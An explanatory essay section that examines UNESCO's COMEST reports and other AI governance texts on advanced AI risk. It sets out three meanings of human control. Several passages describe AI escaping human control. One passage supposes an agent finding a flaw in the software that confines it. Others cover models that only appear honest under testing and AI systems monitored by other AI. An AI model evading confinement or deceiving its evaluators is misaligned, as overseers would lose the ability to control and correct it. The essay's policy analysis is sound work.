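The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in 2024. *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments* (Mantelero, 2020) had examined existing instruments for the Council's committee on AI, as part of a study of whether a new one was feasible. The paper is dated June 2020, two months after UNESCO's working paper.

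The convention binds states that ratify it, which the 2021 Recommendation cannot do, but states accepted binding obligations in exchange for a narrower scope. The obligations apply most directly to public authorities and companies acting for them. Each state has some choice over how to address the risks from other companies. The convention excludes national defence, so it does not cover the weapons that prompted COMEST's work on robots. COMEST's non-binding report could address these weapons, and its advice on them is its most definite.

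The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, like the UNESCO texts, but some of its commitments have deadlines. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

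Even so, a promise with a deadline can be checked whether or not it is legally binding. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have visibly broken its promise. COMEST's advice on police drones can also be checked, because anyone with access to the records could see whether officers had a warrant for a particular flight. It would be much harder to show that a government had failed to promote human flourishing, one of the twelve principles of the 2019 study.

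## What the reports offer on advanced AI risk

Advanced AI risk is the risk that very capable AI causes a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it escapes their control. COMEST's 2017 report discussed how learning machines could cause large accidents, and its 2019 report mentioned the fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but advanced AI risk was not the subject of either report.

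### Catastrophe in the 2017 report

COMEST warns that cognitive robots could cause a catastrophe in conditions unlike those they learned in. For example, a delivery robot trained on dry pavements could have an excellent record and still drive into a flooded underpass, because nothing in its training taught it that water is dangerous.

In the text UNESCO published, COMEST says that faults in complex robots could harm very many people, for example if armed military robots or driverless cars became uncontrollable. The machines would not need aims of their own for this to happen; one bad software update sent to every car of the same make might be enough.

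COMEST also considers misuse, comparing roboticists with chemists, whose work on medicines can help others make chemical weapons. Users may break into a robot's software and reprogram it, so COMEST thinks it would be wrong to blame roboticists for all the harm their products cause. The same problem arises with an AI model that anyone can download, since its developer cannot supervise what users do with it.

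Another passage applies even more directly to advanced AI. COMEST agrees with the researchers Hironori Matsuzaki and Gesa Lindemann that the goal of making robots autonomous conflicts with the goal of making them safe. The learning that lets a robot act alone also makes it harder for investigators to trace why it acted as it did. If that is right, the most useful machines may be the hardest for engineers to check.

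Much of the 2017 report is about who should be held responsible for harm. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues that a similar focus in the debate on autonomous weapons leaves out many possible accidents, including some to which the law of armed conflict would not apply. In IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach lists several ways complex systems fail, including the "normal accident", in which nobody does anything wrong. A perfect rule for assigning blame would not prevent such an accident. COMEST's advice to test new robots on a small scale might prevent one, but a trial in one care home would probably miss a fault that appears only when a million machines run the same software.

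In its history of robots in fiction, COMEST describes machines that turn against people in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where robots kill almost all of humanity, and the film *Colossus* (1970), where two defence computers join forces and take power. It then says that real robots have developed far more slowly and modestly. Later in the report, COMEST says that any reasonable set of recommendations must consider where current trends might lead, but its own recommendations do not address machines that resist being switched off.

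COMEST asks whether engineers could build ethics into a machine. It finds no agreement on which moral theory they should program, and no accepted test of whether a machine had become a reliable moral agent. The lack of a test has become more pressing, because a developer who trains a model to be honest still has to find out whether it is honest in general or has only learned to give honest answers in the test.

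The 2017 report also sets aside two views of technology as too abstract and too radical to help anyone judge an actual robot. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people, in the extreme case by merging them with machines, while bioconservatives want to protect from technology what they see as essential to human life, such as dignity. COMEST prefers to ask which robots people want in their homes, how much work they want to hand over, and whether they may let machines decide who lives and dies.

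Both visions in this passage concern what human beings should become. A person could reject both and still doubt that people will be able to control very capable machines, so the passage is not a dismissal of advanced AI risk.

### The existential threat in the 2019 study

In its 2019 study, COMEST credits the physicist Stephen Hawking with the idea that AI is an existential threat. The World Economic Forum (2015) quotes his warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and a similar one from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The idea was already part of the policy debate, and attributing it to Hawking makes it look like one famous man's opinion. UN News (2018) reported that some legislators and technologists feared that general AI could quickly become superintelligent and escape human control. The same article covered a UNESCO discussion on AI that Peter-Paul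 Verbeek, then a member of COMEST and later its chair, hosted that September.

*Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) also treats the threat mainly as a matter of opinion. It traces people's views of AI to how close they are to it, how much they know about it and how the media present it. It proposes a framework for reducing the perception of threat, to be used alongside risk management. This account may explain why someone fears AI, but it cannot show whether the fear is justified.

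COMEST added that no general-purpose AI existed. This was true in February 2019, but it did not show that the risk could wait, because work on safeguards may need to start years before they are needed. A month earlier, in *To protect us from the risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Salmon, Hancock and Carden (2019) had also described existing AI as narrow, meaning that each system could perform only a specific task, but they concluded that people needed to act at once.

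COMEST's premise is now out of date. General-purpose models prove mathematical theorems and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People can still argue over whether these models count as "general AI", but governments can no longer justify postponing the subject by calling the technology imaginary.

### Three meanings of human control

The 2019 study's main protection against a dangerous machine is its demand for "human control at all times". Catelijne Muller, speaking for a committee that advises the European Union, had already used similar wording. She wanted people to "retain control over these machines at all times", according to City A.M.'s *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society*. Muller also said that it was up to people to decide whether AI should make medical decisions, so in her view a machine could make such a decision and still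 be under human control, as long as people had chosen to allow it. Someone else could read "control at all times" as forbidding machines from making medical decisions at all.

Human control can mean at least three things. COMEST did not draw the distinction below and is not responsible for how it is used in the test cases.

- **Approval:** a person agrees to each act before the machine carries it out.
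- **Intervention:** the machine acts by itself, but a person can stop or override it.
- **Advance limits:** people decide beforehand what the machine may do, and it acts alone within those limits.

The 2017 report allows for control through limits set in advance and through human intervention. Its table of responsibility includes robots that decide for themselves under a preset policy and machines that a person can take over when serious harm is possible.

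#### Driverless taxis

Nobody can approve every steering decision a driverless taxi makes. Remote staff may be able to help a car that is stuck, but they can hardly react in the second before a crash. People therefore control the cars mostly by setting limits in advance, such as the streets and weather in which the cars may drive. COMEST's proposal to make the human driver fully responsible for life-and-death decisions does not work here, since the only person in the car may be a passenger in the back seat.

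Fortune reported in November 2026 that California had barred the taxi company Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then suspended driverless freeway rides across the country but continued to serve city streets. People regained control by tightening the limits after the cars had made mistakes, which was good enough because the mistakes were minor. Requiring a human driver would also have a drawback, since by Waymo's own analysis its cars are involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

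#### Autonomous weapons

With weapons, an officer can at least approve each target. But if the officer has five seconds to accept a computer's suggestion, the approval may be little more than a formality. Intervening requires a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam.

Limits set in advance are the most troubling form of control. A commander could restrict a weapon to one valley, one night and one type of vehicle, and let it select whom to kill. A government could call this human control, although COMEST holds that machines should not make such decisions at all. In 2017 COMEST urged states to decide what kind and degree of control weapons require. The phrase "at all times" in the 2019 study specifies when people must have control, but not what kind.

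#### AI agents that work for days

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. In three days of work, it may take thousands of steps. A supervisor who had to approve every step would soon be approving them without reading. It is more practical for the supervisor to intervene when something goes wrong, but they have to notice the problem first, and it may happen at night. A company can use a second AI system to monitor the first, but its control then depends on the second system's reliability.

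A sensible arrangement combines all three forms. The company could let the agent freely edit a copy of its software, require approval before the agent spends money or deletes customer records, and keep a way to shut the agent down. These restrictions work only if the agent cannot get around them. An agent that is very good at programming might find a flaw in the software that confines it, whereas a taxi confined to certain streets will not look for one. The 2019 study's principle does not address this possibility, which is the main difference between advanced AI risk and ordinary product safety.

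All three forms also require people competent to exercise them. In the 2017 report, COMEST worries that doctors and army commanders who rely on artificial moral advisers could lose the ability to make moral judgements, much as calculators weakened people's arithmetic. Similarly, a supervisor who has not written a program for five years may judge an AI agent's work poorly.

The 2021 Recommendation is more precise than the 2019 study. It says people may hand over control to AI systems in limited contexts, as long as the decision to do so remains theirs, but that as a rule they should not hand over decisions about life and death. This is much closer to setting limits in advance than to requiring human approval of every action.

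#### Decisions in government

The difference between these meanings would matter even more if governments handed public decisions to AI. People who disagreed about this could all endorse "human control at all times", because the phrase does not specify which decisions people may delegate or how they must be able to take them back. Suppose a country voted to let an AI system set its tax rates but kept the right to reverse that decision. Its citizens would have control through advance limits and intervention, but they would not approve each rate. The safety of this arrangement would depend on whether they could still take the power back after ten years, if by then few officials remembered how to set a tax and the system's advice shaped most of what voters read about it.

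### Present harms and long-term risks

COMEST gave far more attention to existing and near-future technology than to superintelligence. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, defended that emphasis in a Social Trends Institute interview, *"Robot Ethics" Is Not an Oxymoron*, soon after COMEST released the 2017 report. He had just spoken at a UNESCO event on robot ethics, where he objected that Musk and the transhumanists were creating a climate of fear and focusing on science fiction, and asked for more attention to problems that affect people's daily lives. His examples include addictive phones, care robots for vulnerable old people and responsibility for self-driving car crashes.

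Coeckelbergh welcomed COMEST's work but criticized the wider debate. He was not a complete outsider, since COMEST had drawn on his research in its 2017 report. His case for concrete problems is reasonable, because a commission whose sessions are about a year apart cannot study everything, and people were already using the phones. But he also complained that policymakers and philosophers usually offer laws and principles too late, when the technology is already in use. That complaint counts against leaving advanced AI for later, since a machine that could prove new theorems and write most of a company's software would have sounded like science fiction in 2017.

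Other researchers deny that people have to choose between near-term and long-term concerns. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that the two are connected, because work on making today's systems reliable and understandable can also help with more powerful ones. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020) pointed out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions, including how capable a system is, how soon its effects will come, how certain they are and how extreme they would be. COMEST's advice on autonomous weapons fits neither label well, because the weapons were already in development and could cause extreme harm.

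Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) added that people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about human extinction could both support a law requiring companies to report serious AI failures. This is a good argument for cooperation where the remedies overlap, but some do not. A rule that entitles loan applicants to an explanation will not reveal whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A regulator with 20 inspectors also has to decide which problems they should investigate.

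Some AI guidelines did consider the long term. The 84 documents in the survey by Jobin and colleagues include the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles, which mention catastrophic and existential risks, and OpenAI's charter, which is about AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. None of the survey's eleven categories is specifically about loss of control. The closest is non-maleficence, which combines safety, security, precaution and several kinds of harm. The total of 60 documents in that category therefore cannot be used to work out how many were concerned with losing control of AI, or whether COMEST was unusual in saying little about it.

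Verbeek had an opportunity to discuss long-term risks on COMEST's behalf at a United Nations forum in Geneva in April 2019. A moderator gave panellists two minutes to answer one of three questions, one of which was about the immediate and potential long-term ethical challenges of AI. According to the transcript, WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Verbeek chose to answer all three by summarising the 2019 study. He called AI a technology of the mind, comparable to writing or the printing press, and asked how it would affect medical diagnosis, court verdicts, journalism and policing.

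These are long-term questions, since the effects of printing took centuries to unfold, but they concern gradual changes in how people think. Verbeek did not mention catastrophe in that answer. Konstantinos Karachalios of the engineers' association IEEE, on the same panel, asked what would happen if computers linked to systems for responding to nuclear attack made an error. Verbeek had only two minutes, so the omission does not prove much, but his choice of topics matches the study's emphasis.

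UNESCO faced the issue more directly in 2023, when more than a thousand technology workers called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, they asked, among other things, whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Musto (2023) reports in *UN agency calls on governments to implement global ethical framework for AI* that UNESCO responded on 30 March by urging governments to implement the 2021 Recommendation immediately, saying that the text provided all the necessary safeguards.

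The statement, which Robotics & Automation News (2023) reprinted, lists UNESCO's particular concerns as discrimination, stereotyping, disinformation, privacy, data protection, and human and environmental rights. Loss of control is not on the list. UNESCO was right that industry could not be left to regulate itself, and national laws would outlast the six-month pause that the letter proposed. But the claim about safeguards was too strong. The Recommendation has no legal force, and a government could carry out everything in it and still have no rule for deciding when a model was too dangerous to train.
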